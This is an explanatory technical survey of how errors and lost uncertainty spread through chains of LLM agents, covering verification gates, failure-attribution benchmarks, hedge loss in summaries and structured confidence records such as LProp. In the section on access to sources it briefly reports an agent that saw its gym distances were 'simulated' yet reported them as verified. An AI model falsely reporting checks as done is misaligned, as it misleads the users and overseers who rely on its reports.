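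All these results depend on gates that had the correct values. A company that analyses a new filing has the document but no list of correct values, so its gate would have to find the right line and year for every figure. It would probably miss more errors and reject more correct numbers than the gates in the experiment, where only one of 266 interventions rejected a correct value.

Some handoffs have no document to check against, so a gate can only test written rules. *Maat* (2026) describes such a system and gives the example of an invented discount that turns into a wrong invoice. The system can reject the discount only if it breaks one of those rules. The main attraction of a gate that uses the agent's confidence is that it doesn't need the right answer.

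### Chains that keep the question in view

Errors shrank in the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, where every agent could also see the original question. Half of the chains had two agents and half had three. Judging by the average scores, GPT-5.3 always answered first, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and, in the three-agent chains, Llama 3 70B.

The software calculated the mismatch score from a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgement of whether each claim was supported. In two-agent chains, the score fell from 0.413 to 0.345, a smaller drop than in three-agent chains.

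Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims in one answer with their closest counterparts in the next:

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| False claim kept | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Made worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
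| Changed in meaning | 2.1% | 1.3% |

*Claim-level results from Jamshidi and colleagues.*

Errors were therefore corrected much more often than they grew. Average mismatch scores also varied by subject, from about 0.27 for answers about photosynthesis and DNA to 0.47 for the Roman Empire and 0.49 for black holes.

Because Llama always came last in the three-agent chains, part of the improvement may come from the way Llama writes. In a separate comparison of six model orders, the final mismatch score was 0.26 to 0.27 when Llama came last and 0.33 to 0.34 when GPT-5.3 did, which suggests that the choice of last model matters. Even GPT-5.3's scores in last place were better than its average of 0.418 as first agent, so the earlier answers probably helped. But Jamshidi and colleagues believe that in at least one order that began with Llama, the later agents made a good first answer worse by rewriting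 it.

A lower mismatch score doesn't necessarily mean fewer false statements. The software may count a true claim as unsupported if it resembles none of the reference facts, so an agent can lower the score by cutting correct but unusual details. The agent sequences that ended with GPT-5.3 had the highest mismatch scores and the best factual accuracy (0.79, against 0.77 with Llama last).

### Access to sources

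These chains probably differed from the financial ones partly because of what the agents could check. An agent that has the question and learned about photosynthesis in training can work out its own answer and notice a disagreement. The financial Reviewer had no filings, and few models would reliably recall a company's costs for a given year. It could only check the report for internal consistency, and a report built on one false number can still be consistent.

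But the studies also differ in the errors they examined and how they measured them. Singh and Pawar inserted false numbers and looked for them in the final report, while Jamshidi and colleagues averaged a score over mistakes the models made themselves. A cleaner test would give the financial Reviewer the filings and change nothing else.

Even then, the Reviewer might not use them. The previous section described agents that had the correct evidence and still adopted another agent's wrong answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how errors enter agents' work, found the same weakness in longer tasks. In 68 of the runs it covers (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before its effects became visible. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven of these runs. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent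 acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify information about gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Giving every agent the source is therefore unlikely to be enough. A builder can make comparison with the source a separate step and design the handoff to make that step easy. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) describes a handoff in which the lead agent copies each of the user's requirements word for word and adds a simple rule that software can test. A later agent may still rewrite the rest of the text, but the system can compare the final action with the original requirement. Singh and Pawar suggest passing on citations or typed data fields for the same reason, though they didn't test either.

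### Tracing a failure back to its step

When someone does notice a wrong result, the builder needs to know which step to fix. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can identify that step. It used 693 records of agents at work, averaging 7.6 steps each, and 443 of them ended in a plausible but wrong answer. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right. Annotators reading the records with help from language models at first agreed on this step only 77.9% of the time.

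The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the right step in 41.1% of the failures, against 8.7% for random guessing. It did best on reasoning errors, at 64.4%. Tool-use errors, such as a wrong setting or a missing call, were the hardest. Gemini scored 14.6% on these errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score, 19.4%. The introduction to *AgentHallu* gives Gemini's score as 11.6%, but the detailed results show that this is the average of five commercial models.

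GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on records of up to five steps to 23.9% on those with 11 or more. Showing GPT-5 one step at a time, and stopping as soon as it reported an error, raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7% but used more than three times as many tokens. All these scores are lower than they would be on a random sample, because the researchers removed every case on which four model judges agreed.

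In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into records of real agents and asked 14 models for the earliest wrong step. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 76.2% of the time in English and 54.9% in Chinese. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, scored 70.4% in English on this test but only 7.2% on AgentHallu, so most of the difference between results on the two tests must come from the tests themselves. Inserted errors are probably much easier to find than the ones agents make themselves. If so, the detection rates in the financial experiments, which also used inserted errors, are likely to be optimistic.

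A model can also score well on some tests by guessing. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that a rule that always blames the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. In their own set of failures, most agents had given up, and the labels placed the blame at the point where the agent stopped. The rule did little better than chance on failures where replaying the run confirmed which step was decisive.

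Models trace errors more accurately when they have a record of what each step inherited. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this on Who&When, a collection of failed runs by groups of agents. With the raw log, Claude Opus 5 found the decisive step in 46.4% of 125 runs. Its accuracy rose to 52.0% when another call to the model first summarised each agent's inputs and outputs and linked reused work to its origin, and to 55.2% when it could explore a more flexible version of this record itself. The gain is only 11 runs, and on a smaller set of hand-built systems the best result was 29.3%.

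A builder can also save all the intermediate texts and trace individual claims through them. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a method in which a model splits the final output into claims and checks each against the texts that fed directly into that output. If they support the claim, the model checks the texts that fed into those, and so on back to the source. When it reaches texts that don't support the claim, the error probably entered at the step just after them. For the Boeing report, the model would find the $71.2 billion in the Writer's, Analyst's and Researcher's texts but not in the company's filing, so the error would be traced to the Researcher.

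The method can also reveal when only the wording of a claim changes. Microsoft's blog post about it, *VeriTrail*, follows a claim about car sales in China. An intermediate text suggested that problems with disposing of and repairing electric-car batteries "may also contribute" to weak sales, but the final answer stated that repair problems did contribute.

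## Why later agents do not see the first agent's doubt

In the example about car sales in China, the final answer kept the topic of an intermediate text but dropped its "may". Many chains lose doubt even earlier, because their agents pass on labels or commands, which can't include a "may".

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a doubtful upstream decision comes to look certain because the next agent receives only the result, with no sign of the doubt. The paper calls this confidence laundering.

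### From a close choice to a clean label

When an agent has more than one option, it gives some probability to several candidates, such as different folders or search queries, before it produces an output. But the next step accepts only one, since a search engine needs one query and a file needs one location. An agent that is nearly certain and an agent that is mostly guessing can therefore pass on the same output. The next agent then treats this output as sound because it is well formed. A complete command looks ready to run, and a filled-in field looks as if someone has checked it.

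Suppose the Sorter gives one note a 99% chance of belonging in Resources and a 1% chance of belonging in Projects, and gives another note chances of 51% and 49%. It moves both to Resources, and the Connector cannot tell from their location which choice was close. Shi and colleagues measure this loss by entropy, which is zero when one option is certain and one bit when two options are equally likely. The 99/1 choice has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and the 51/49 choice has almost exactly one bit.

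Losing the percentages matters more in a large batch. Suppose 100 notes arrive in Resources, half of them after a 51/49 choice and half after a 99/1 choice, and the Sorter's percentages are well calibrated. About 25 notes are then in the wrong folder, nearly all of them from the close choices. A user who had the percentages could review the 50 close choices and find almost every mistake. From the folder name alone, the Connector can infer at most that 75% of the notes are in the right place. For distinguishing misfiled notes from correctly filed ones, the percentages have an AUROC of 0.82, while the folder name has 0.5, which is no better than chance.

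Most of this argument follows from the design of the interface, but whether the next agent trusts its input depends on how that agent behaves. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models use uncertainty, lists misplaced trust in such input as a key concern in multi-agent systems. As an earlier section described, agents vary widely in how readily they accept wrong answers. But a more suspicious Connector would not solve the problem, because if it sees only the folder name, it has to distrust all 100 notes or none of them.

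Confidence laundering can also hide the ambiguity in a question. In an example from Shi and colleagues, an agent must find where the composer of *The Dark Knight*'s soundtrack was born. The film has two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the agent passes on only that Zimmer wrote the music and was born in Germany. A later agent that checks Zimmer's birthplace will find it correct and may never learn that there was a second composer.

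### Lost doubt and lost sources

Losing the doubt has a different effect from losing the source. The Connector can tell from the figure "51%" that it should stop, but it can't work out the right folder without the note. If it receives only the note, it may be able to work out the folder, but it has no reason to recheck this note before the other 99.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) tested both kinds of information in sub-agents' reports to a lead agent. On GAIA2, a benchmark for agents, success fell when the reports left out the sub-agent's state (its progress, uncertainty and obstacles), and fell most when they left out the evidence from tools. The state covers more than doubt, so this result doesn't isolate the value of a confidence level, but it suggests that a source and a statement of doubt are useful for different reasons.

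An agent that receives neither can still estimate the risk from the output. For example, the Connector might notice that a folder name looks odd. But as Shi and colleagues point out, an estimate based only on the output must be the same for identical outputs, so even a very good estimator can't tell the 51/49 note apart from the 99/1 note.

Real outputs often contain traces of doubt. Shi and colleagues had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, search the web to answer questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. The model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers counted it as uncertain about a question if its answers varied widely in meaning. A predictor given only the final answer distinguished uncertain cases from certain ones with an AUROC of 0.618, a little better than chance. It did better when it was also given a signal of the model's uncertainty.

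The later agent's own uncertainty is also a poor guide to the first agent's. *Lost in Communication* applied four standard uncertainty measures to both agents in pairs where one relays the other's reply. Across three open models, the relaying agent's uncertainty correlated only weakly with that of the agent that wrote the reply, even when the relayed content was fixed. This is plausible because a model can be very likely to repeat a message correctly whether or not the message is true.

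### The data-processing inequality

The formal reason is a result from information theory called the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose that X affects Y, that Y affects Z, and that Z depends on X only through Y. This is written X→Y→Z, and the inequality is:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof is short. There are two ways to add up the information that Y and Z together hold about X:

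I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already knows Y. It is zero because Z depends on X only through Y. The term I(X;Y|Z) can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't be larger than I(X;Y).

In the batch of 100 notes, let X be whether the Sorter's choice was close or clear, Y the folder name, and Z the Connector's estimate of the risk. Half the choices were close, so X contains one bit. Every note has the same folder name, so the mutual information I(X;Y) is zero, and I(X;Z) must be zero too. If the Sorter tended to put doubtful notes in a folder called Miscellaneous, the name would reveal part of that bit, and the Connector could recover at most that part.

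The inequality sets an upper limit on information, but a handoff doesn't have to lose any, since a perfect copy keeps all of it. Later agents can also make information more useful, for instance by calculating a growth rate from two figures.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the same inequality to the correct answer instead of the doubt. A message written from a longer context can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. Tran and Kiela conclude that an ideal single agent with the full context would do at least as well as a group of agents that pass messages.

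### What it costs to pass on the original input

The limit no longer holds if the Connector also receives the original note and the Sorter's instructions, because Z can then depend on the evidence directly and not only through the folder name. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) shows this for agents that revise their answers in rounds. Without new material, their answers can't gain information about the evidence between rounds, but they can if a later step has direct access to it.

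The note gives the Connector the source but doesn't show that the Sorter was unsure. The Connector may find the note ambiguous, but it would be making a new judgement. If it uses the same model and instructions as the Sorter, its judgement will probably be similar, and the chain will have done the same job twice.

Passing on the source also gives the agents more to read. Suppose a document has 10,000 tokens and each of five agents writes 1,000. The agents read 14,000 tokens in total if each one after the first reads only the previous output, and 54,000 if each of them also receives the document.

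Longer inputs can also make agents less reliable. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) mentions this effect, known as context rot, as a drawback of relying on a single agent. Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an article based on one real incident, that every token competes for the lead agent's attention, so a sub-agent is valuable mainly for the material it keeps out of the lead agent's context.

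For the same reason, the argument for a single agent is weaker in practice than in theory. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) notes that the argument assumes the agent uses a long context perfectly. When Tran and Kiela heavily damaged the context by masking or replacing parts of it, the single agent fell behind. *PACE* (2026) adds that the comparison holds only for a fixed budget of reasoning tokens.

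A builder doesn't need to pass on everything. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* cites a formula for how much log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, increases when a message M replaces a full history H. The increase is I(A;H|M), where A is the correct answer. This is the information about the answer that the history contains and the message lacks, so leaving out irrelevant material doesn't increase the error. In the batch of notes, a single bit per note, "close" or "clear", would show the user where nearly all the mistakes are.

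### Information cascades

Economists have a similar model of people who see what others did but not why. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch describe people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private hint that is right with probability p, and sees all earlier decisions but none of the earlier hints.

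The first person follows their own hint. The second person follows theirs if it agrees with the first decision, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the first two decisions match, they outweigh any single hint, so the third person should copy them whatever their own hint is. Everyone afterwards is in the same position and also copies, which is called an information cascade. If the first two decisions differ, they cancel out and the process starts again with the third person.

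The chance that the crowd ends up copying the wrong decision is:

(1−p)(2−p) / (2(1−p+p²))

If each person's hint is right 70% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong answer about 25% of the time, however many people join. If everyone could see all the hints, a large crowd would almost always be right.

The crowd and the agent chain both pass on decisions without the reasons for them. But people in a cascade all face the same decision and rationally ignore their own evidence, whereas the Connector has a different job from the Sorter and may have no evidence about the folder at all. The agent chain also loses information earlier. In the simple cascade model, all hints are equally strong, so the first decision fully reveals the first hint, but the Sorter's decision doesn't reveal whether the choice was 51/49 or 99/1.

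A chain in which every agent sees the original question is closer to the economists' cascade model, because each agent could form its own view. But the agents described in an earlier section adopted a wrong answer despite having enough evidence to correct it. Their behavior resembles a cascade, but it isn't the rational copying in that model.

Cascades are also fragile. A little new public information can change everyone's decision, because people in the model know that the later copies add no evidence. But in the note-taking crew, a user may take the Connector's links and the Librarian's healthy metrics as confirmation that the note is in the right folder.

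### Hedges in summaries

Agents that pass on prose can express their doubt. The Sorter could write that a note probably belongs in Resources but might belong in Projects, and this output would differ from the one for a note it was sure about. But the next agent may drop the hedge when it rewrites the sentence.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. For example, one trial found that certain doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them.

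Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in how broad their conclusions were. Asking models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. However, Peters and Chin-Yee measured the scope of claims, not the doubt in them, and many of the broader claims still contained words such as "may" or "suggests". The models they tested date from early 2025 or before.

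Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to reword sentences about scientific findings and X-rays, then had another model judge whether each new version sounded more or less certain. Depending on the model, certainty changed in 30% to 49% of cases on average. Most of the models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

The changes sometimes built up. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own versions of the X-ray sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. Larger models did not reliably do better. Extra instructions, including one to preserve certainty, reduced the share of changed scientific paraphrases from 51% to 40%.

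Some of these changes may be noise, since human raters agreed only weakly about which text sounded more certain, but noise alone wouldn't explain why increases in certainty were more common. The problem was smaller when the models worked on whole documents, affecting 15% to 25% of claims in academic abstracts and 2% to 5% of sentences in X-ray reports.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied much longer chains, in which 100 successive copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash each passed on the "important parts" of a text. In a short news article, hedges had a half-life of one step, while the name of the city always survived. The article contained only two hedges, but a second experiment examined doubt more closely, using ten texts that stated the same facts about artificial sweeteners in tones from very tentative to extremely assertive.

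The texts' assertiveness scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and all ended near 4.4. The variance between them fell by 98.5%. Tentative texts became more confident and assertive ones less so, until different levels of doubt sounded almost the same, much as the folder name makes the Sorter's two notes look alike. Most working chains are far shorter than 100 steps, so they would probably lose less of this difference.

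The wording of a hedge may affect whether it survives summarization. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese medical videos mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal hedges became somewhat more common. A fixed confidence field might therefore be safer than a casual remark, especially if ordinary software copies it between steps.

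### Passing doubt to a capable agent

Shi and colleagues also found that an uncertainty signal made every downstream model they evaluated less overconfident. Neither the text nor the appendix explains the task or how they measured overconfidence, so the result is weak evidence for how much a real chain would benefit.

Marking outputs as low-confidence is useful only if the marked outputs are the ones likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this by adding hedges to an AI's statements. When the researchers hedged exactly the wrong statements, acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of the correct ones did not change significantly. When they placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, 69% of the hedges were on wrong statements. Acceptance of the correct statements that were hedged fell from 87% to 49%, although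 the differences in this condition were not statistically significant. The study concerns people working with AI, and agents may react differently.

According to Shi and colleagues, even a capable downstream agent's own checks for weak input don't replace a confidence signal from the earlier agent. They consider such checks useful and often necessary, but argue that they come after the handoff and can't fully recover the earlier doubt. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) makes a stronger claim about a related failure, in which a statement gains unearned authority by passing through a tool. It argues that the architecture causes this failure, which occurs however good the model is.

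These replies are convincing when the agent receives only a label. Even a very capable Connector could not tell a 51/49 choice from a 99/1 choice by reading the word "Resources". The replies are less convincing when the agent also has the note and the filing rules. The user wants the note in the right folder, and a strong Connector could sort it again without knowing about the Sorter's doubt. In Barrak's chains, where every agent had the question, Claude repaired about half of the errors it received.

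But sorting every note again would double the work. With the Sorter's percentages, even a very capable Connector could recheck 50 notes instead of 100 and still find nearly all the mistakes.

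## What a structured confidence record can contain

The Sorter's percentages show which notes to recheck, but not how to settle the doubt about each. A confidence record, the data that an agent attaches to its output to show how sure it is, can also cover what the agent doubts and why. A richer record gives later agents more options, but it takes more work to produce and contains more that can be wrong.

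### Tags and numbers

The GitHub issue proposes the simplest record, a tag of high, medium or low. The tag adds only a few tokens and lets the Connector treat two notes in the same folder differently. But the Sorter decides what counts as "low", so every later agent has to use the same cut-off.

A numeric confidence score lets each agent set its own cut-off. The Connector might accept a 70% chance that the folder is right, because a wrong link is easy to remove, while an agent that deletes duplicate notes might require 99%. A user without time to review 50 notes can start with the least certain ones. A number takes up no more space than a tag, but it looks precise even if the agent had little basis for it, so the builder has to check it against real results.

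A single confidence score can mislead when an output has several parts. Suppose the Sorter also records when the user wrote the note, and is 51% sure of the folder and 99% sure of the date. An agent that builds a timeline needs only the date and could safely go ahead, but a score of about 50% for the whole output would stop it. Separate scores for each field solve this, but they give the builder more numbers to check. They also suit forms better than prose, which an agent would first have to split into claims.

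### Reasons for doubt

Two notes with the same score can need different responses. Suppose the Sorter gives Resources a 51% chance for both of these:

- A list of tile suppliers belongs in Projects if the user is renovating a kitchen. The vault has a list of current projects, so the Connector can look this up.
- A page about Japanese rail passes belongs in Projects if the user is planning a trip. Nothing in the vault shows whether they are, so someone has to ask them.

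If the Connector has only the score, it must treat both notes the same way. It will either ask the user a question that a lookup would have answered, or search the vault for an answer that isn't there.

A field for the reason for the uncertainty solves this. If the Sorter picks from a short list of codes, such as missing context, conflicting evidence and ambiguous request, ordinary software can respond with a lookup, a comparison of sources or a question to the user, respectively. The list needs only as many codes as there are different responses.

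In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi and colleagues also argue that different kinds of doubt need different responses. In one of their examples, an agent must work out whether the author of *The Great Gatsby* or the inventor of the World Wide Web attended the older university. The agent may be unsure whether to compare Princeton with the University of Oxford or with The Queen's College, which is part of Oxford. A low confidence score would warn the next agent but wouldn't show that the doubt is about which institution to compare.

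However, a model may misidentify the source of its uncertainty. Shi and colleagues warn that written explanations of uncertainty are sensitive to phrasing and may not be calibrated.

### Alternatives, sources and checks

The reason code sends the Connector to the list of projects, but to use what it finds there, the Connector also needs to know the Sorter's other options. A weighted list of alternatives shows that the 49% not assigned to Resources all went to Projects, which the 51% score for Resources doesn't show on its own.

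Suppose the Connector finds a kitchen renovation on the list, and that this is four times as likely if the note belongs in Projects as if it belongs in Resources. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the note belongs in Projects is now:

(0.49 × 4) / (0.49 × 4 + 0.51) ≈ 79%

The Connector can therefore suggest a better folder without sorting the note again. Weighted alternatives take more work to produce than one score, and they help only if the right folder is among them. A list that doesn't cover every folder should have an "other" entry for the remaining probability.

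Links to sources and a list of checks let the next agent verify the result instead of relying on the Sorter's judgement. The next agent should trust a score of 90% more if the Sorter looked up the current projects. It can also skip checks the Sorter has already made. But opening the sources uses tokens, and the files may have changed since. An agent may also claim a check it didn't make, as in the earlier example of the gyms. It is safer for the software that runs a check to write the entry.

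### A record for the misfiled note

If the misfiled note is the list of tile suppliers, the Sorter's record could look like this:

```json
{
  "note": "tile-suppliers.md",
  "output": { "folder": "Resources", "written": "2026-11-30" },
  "confidence": {
    "level": "low",
    "local": { "folder": 0.51, "written": 0.99 },
    "cumulative": { "folder": 0.51, "written": 0.99 },
    "reason": {
      "code": "missing_context",
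      "detail": "Belongs in Projects if a kitchen renovation is under way."
    },
    "candidates": { "Resources": 0.51, "Projects": 0.49 },
    "sources": ["Inbox/tile-suppliers.md", "filing-rules.md"],
    "checks": { "folder_exists": "passed", "current_projects": "not_run" }
  }
}
```

The skipped check of current projects would settle the matter. For the note about rail passes, the scores would be the same, but the code would be "ambiguous_request" and the detail would contain a question for the user.

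This record takes roughly 200 tokens, or 20,000 for a batch of 100 notes. A builder can reduce this total by writing the full record only for close choices. Ordinary software can also read the level and the code, and pass the record to the next model only when there is something to resolve.

### Local and cumulative confidence

The record has two sets of scores. Local confidence is an agent's estimate that its own step is right, assuming its input is correct. Cumulative confidence is an estimate that the output is right, allowing for possible errors in earlier steps. The two are equal here because the Sorter is the first agent.

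Local and cumulative confidence differ in the Connector's record. Suppose the links can be right only if the note belongs in the Resources folder, and the Connector is 98% sure of them if it does. Its local confidence is 98%, but its cumulative confidence also depends on the 51% confidence in the folder, so it is 0.51 × 0.98, or about 50%.

If the Librarian mistakes the 98% for cumulative confidence, it will treat links that are as likely to be wrong as right as nearly certain. The doubt is then lost even though every agent attached a number. If the Librarian instead mistakes the 50% for local confidence and multiplies it by the Sorter's 51%, it counts the same doubt twice and gets about 25%, which makes the chain too cautious.

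A field named only "confidence" makes both mistakes more likely. Even when the local scores are accurate, the cumulative score may not be. Lin and colleagues show by counterexample that an agent can be well calibrated at every step but not over the whole run.

### Samples and ranked lists in older pipelines

Language-processing researchers worked on this problem long before LLM agents existed. Their pipelines might identify the names in a text, then analyse its grammar, then work out who did what to whom. Each program usually passed on only its best guess. Some passed on a ranked list of guesses instead, though the entries in such a list often differ only in small details.

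Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006), in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, treated a pipeline of programs as a Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Each program drew an output at random according to its probabilities and passed this sample to the next program. After many repetitions, the system chose the most common final answer. This improved results on two tasks, finding who did what to whom and judging whether one text implies another.

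With 100 samples, the tile note would go into Resources about 51 times and Projects about 49 times. A link that the Connector makes in almost every run doesn't depend on the folder, so it is safe to create. Running an LLM agent 100 times is expensive, though, and the runs would have to be simulated so that no files move. With two weighted candidates, two runs, one for each, would give the same information. Sampling makes more sense when an output has too many possible versions to list.

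### Signals from inside the model

The richest record would include the model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes internally before producing words. They may contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in the text. According to Shi and colleagues, a builder could convert them into a risk score, turn them into a few extra inputs for the next model, or pass some of them on directly.

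Shi and colleagues tested three extra signals in their experiment with Qwen-1.5B, in which a predictor had to recognise when the model had been uncertain.

| Signal passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

*Results from *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*.*

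Each richer signal did better than the score, but the score's low result reflects the particular score the study used, not a general weakness of single numbers. The study's measure of uncertainty, the variation in meaning between repeated answers, is also a single number, and passing it on would have identified the uncertain cases almost perfectly.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. In a set of 600 questions, about 79% counted as uncertain under the study's strict definition. If the comparison used the same labels, a predictor that always answered "uncertain" would have been as accurate as the one with a written description.

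The experiment used one dataset and a small model. The researchers chose a small model because a stronger one might have been uncertain about too few questions. They tested whether a predictor could recognise uncertainty, but not whether an agent would make better decisions.

The same group later studied a more useful question, whether an answer was wrong. In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate this from hidden states and statistics such as word probabilities. Hidden states still had an advantage, but it was much smaller than in the earlier study. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, the network's AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.75 for semantic entropy, a single score based on how much the meaning of sampled answers varies. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, it was 0.72, compared with 0.69 for the best existing score.

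### LProp

LProp is a method for carrying alternative answers forward and revising them. For each candidate answer, its record contains the answer, a weight and 64 numbers that condense the model's hidden state for that answer. The candidates for a yes/no question are "yes" and "no". For an open question, the first agent answers four times, and the record keeps each different answer plus an "other" category.

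The next agent receives this record, the question and any new evidence, but not the text that the first agent read. LProp then revises the weights in two steps:

w̃ᵢ = (1−α)·bᵢ + α·pᵢ

wᵢ ∝ w̃ᵢ·exp(ρᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the inherited weight of answer i, pᵢ is the weight that the new evidence alone would give it, and α sets how much to rely on pᵢ. ρᵢ raises or lowers each answer's weight separately, and a trained network calculates it from the record and the new evidence. The symbol ∝ means that LProp rescales the weights to add up to one.

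The second step resembles Bayes' rule. With α = 0, and with ρ set to log 4 for Projects and 0 for Resources, it changes 49% to 79%, as in the tile example. LProp has to learn ρ from training questions because it isn't given a ratio like "four times as likely". One version uses only the difference between the network's current output and its output for the earlier evidence, so repeating old evidence doesn't change the weights.

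In one recorded case, the first agent answered a multiple-choice statistics question and gave 91.6% weight to the wrong option, D, and 5.1% to the right one, B. B rose to 76.9% after a worked solution arrived, and to 87.3% after a review of that solution. A gate that stops only doubtful outputs would probably have let D through. The researchers chose this case after the fact as an illustration, but it shows that recording alternatives can be useful even when the first agent is confident.

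The main experiments used Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on four question sets. The first agent saw part of the evidence, and the rest arrived later. LProp had the best answers, the highest AUROC and the lowest token use in all eight combinations of model and question set.

| Test | Answer score | AUROC | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 78.7% → 83.1% | 0.70 → 0.80 | 1,633 → 578 |
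| StrategyQA | 67.5% → 72.5% | 0.60 → 0.69 | 4,071 → 1,931 |
| MMLU mathematics | 89.2% → 89.5% | 0.67 → 0.81 | 10,855 → 8,977 |
| HotpotQA | 51.3% → 52.5% | 0.65 → 0.75 | 10,735 → 8,260 |

*Best of four other methods on each measure → LProp, with Qwen3-8B. The answer score is accuracy, except on HotpotQA, where partly matching answers earn partial credit.*

Of the other methods, only AUQ is designed to revise answers. It keeps written explanations of the agent's confidence in memory and has the model reflect when it is unsure. LProp used 61% fewer tokens than AUQ on average, mainly because LProp revises weights without writing text. The token counts leave out training and don't measure running time or memory use.

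LProp also had 512 to 4,096 labelled questions to learn from for each test. Some of its lead over the other methods may come from this training and not from what the record contains. A further experiment with Qwen3-8B is more informative, because it changed what the first agent passed on:

| Test (number of questions) | Before revision | Weights only | Text summary | Full LProp record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
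| BoolQ (1,000) | 709 | 781 | 825 | 840 |
| StrategyQA (480) | 313 | 320 | 352 | 361 |
| MMLU mathematics (314) | 281 | 282 | 285 | 287 |
| HotpotQA (512) | 245 | 242 | 254 | 263 |

*Number of correct answers, from the LProp study.*

The text summary was a 128-token account of the evidence that only the first agent had seen. Across all four tests, the full record added 203 correct answers and the summary added 168, or 83% as many. Weights alone added 77. Most of these gains come from BoolQ, and the gap between the summary and the full record on each test is small enough that chance may explain part of it. A builder without access to hidden states could probably get much of the benefit by passing on a short summary of the evidence, though ordinary agents might benefit less from it than LProp's variants did.

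LProp can't choose an answer that isn't in its record. On BoolQ, where the record always includes the right answer, it corrected 182 of 291 wrong answers, though it also turned 51 right answers into wrong ones. On HotpotQA it corrected only 21 of 267, probably in part because the right answer was often missing from the first agent's four attempts. The Sorter's task is more like BoolQ, because the Sorter can list every folder.

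The method also needs access to hidden states, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. The same model played both roles in each test. A builder who switches to another model may have to retrain LProp's networks.

### Uncertainty in debates

*DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2025) attaches the sender's uncertainty to messages between agents that debate a question over several rounds. It measures the uncertainty from the model's word probabilities and passes it on in two ways. The first method writes a confidence score into the next agent's prompt. The second adjusts the receiving model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input affects the output, so that messages from less certain agents have less influence.

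Adjusting attention generally worked better than writing the score in the prompt, but it requires access to the model's internals. The benefit grew when the uncertainty measure was more accurate.

These results may not apply to a chain. An agent in a debate has the question and its own answer, so it loses little by discounting a doubtful message. If the Connector discounts the word "Resources", it has no replacement unless the record also contains alternatives or a source.

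### Support in agent protocols

Two widely used protocols for agents leave builders to define their own confidence record. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools and data. Its schema allows three annotations on a piece of content: the intended audience, a priority and the time of the last change. The priority measures how important the data is, though a developer could mistake it for confidence because it runs from 0 to 1.

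GenMCP, a software library with types generated from the official schema, lists five fields for the result of a tool call, none of them for confidence. The closest is "isError", which marks a failed call. A silent error would not set it, because the call succeeded.

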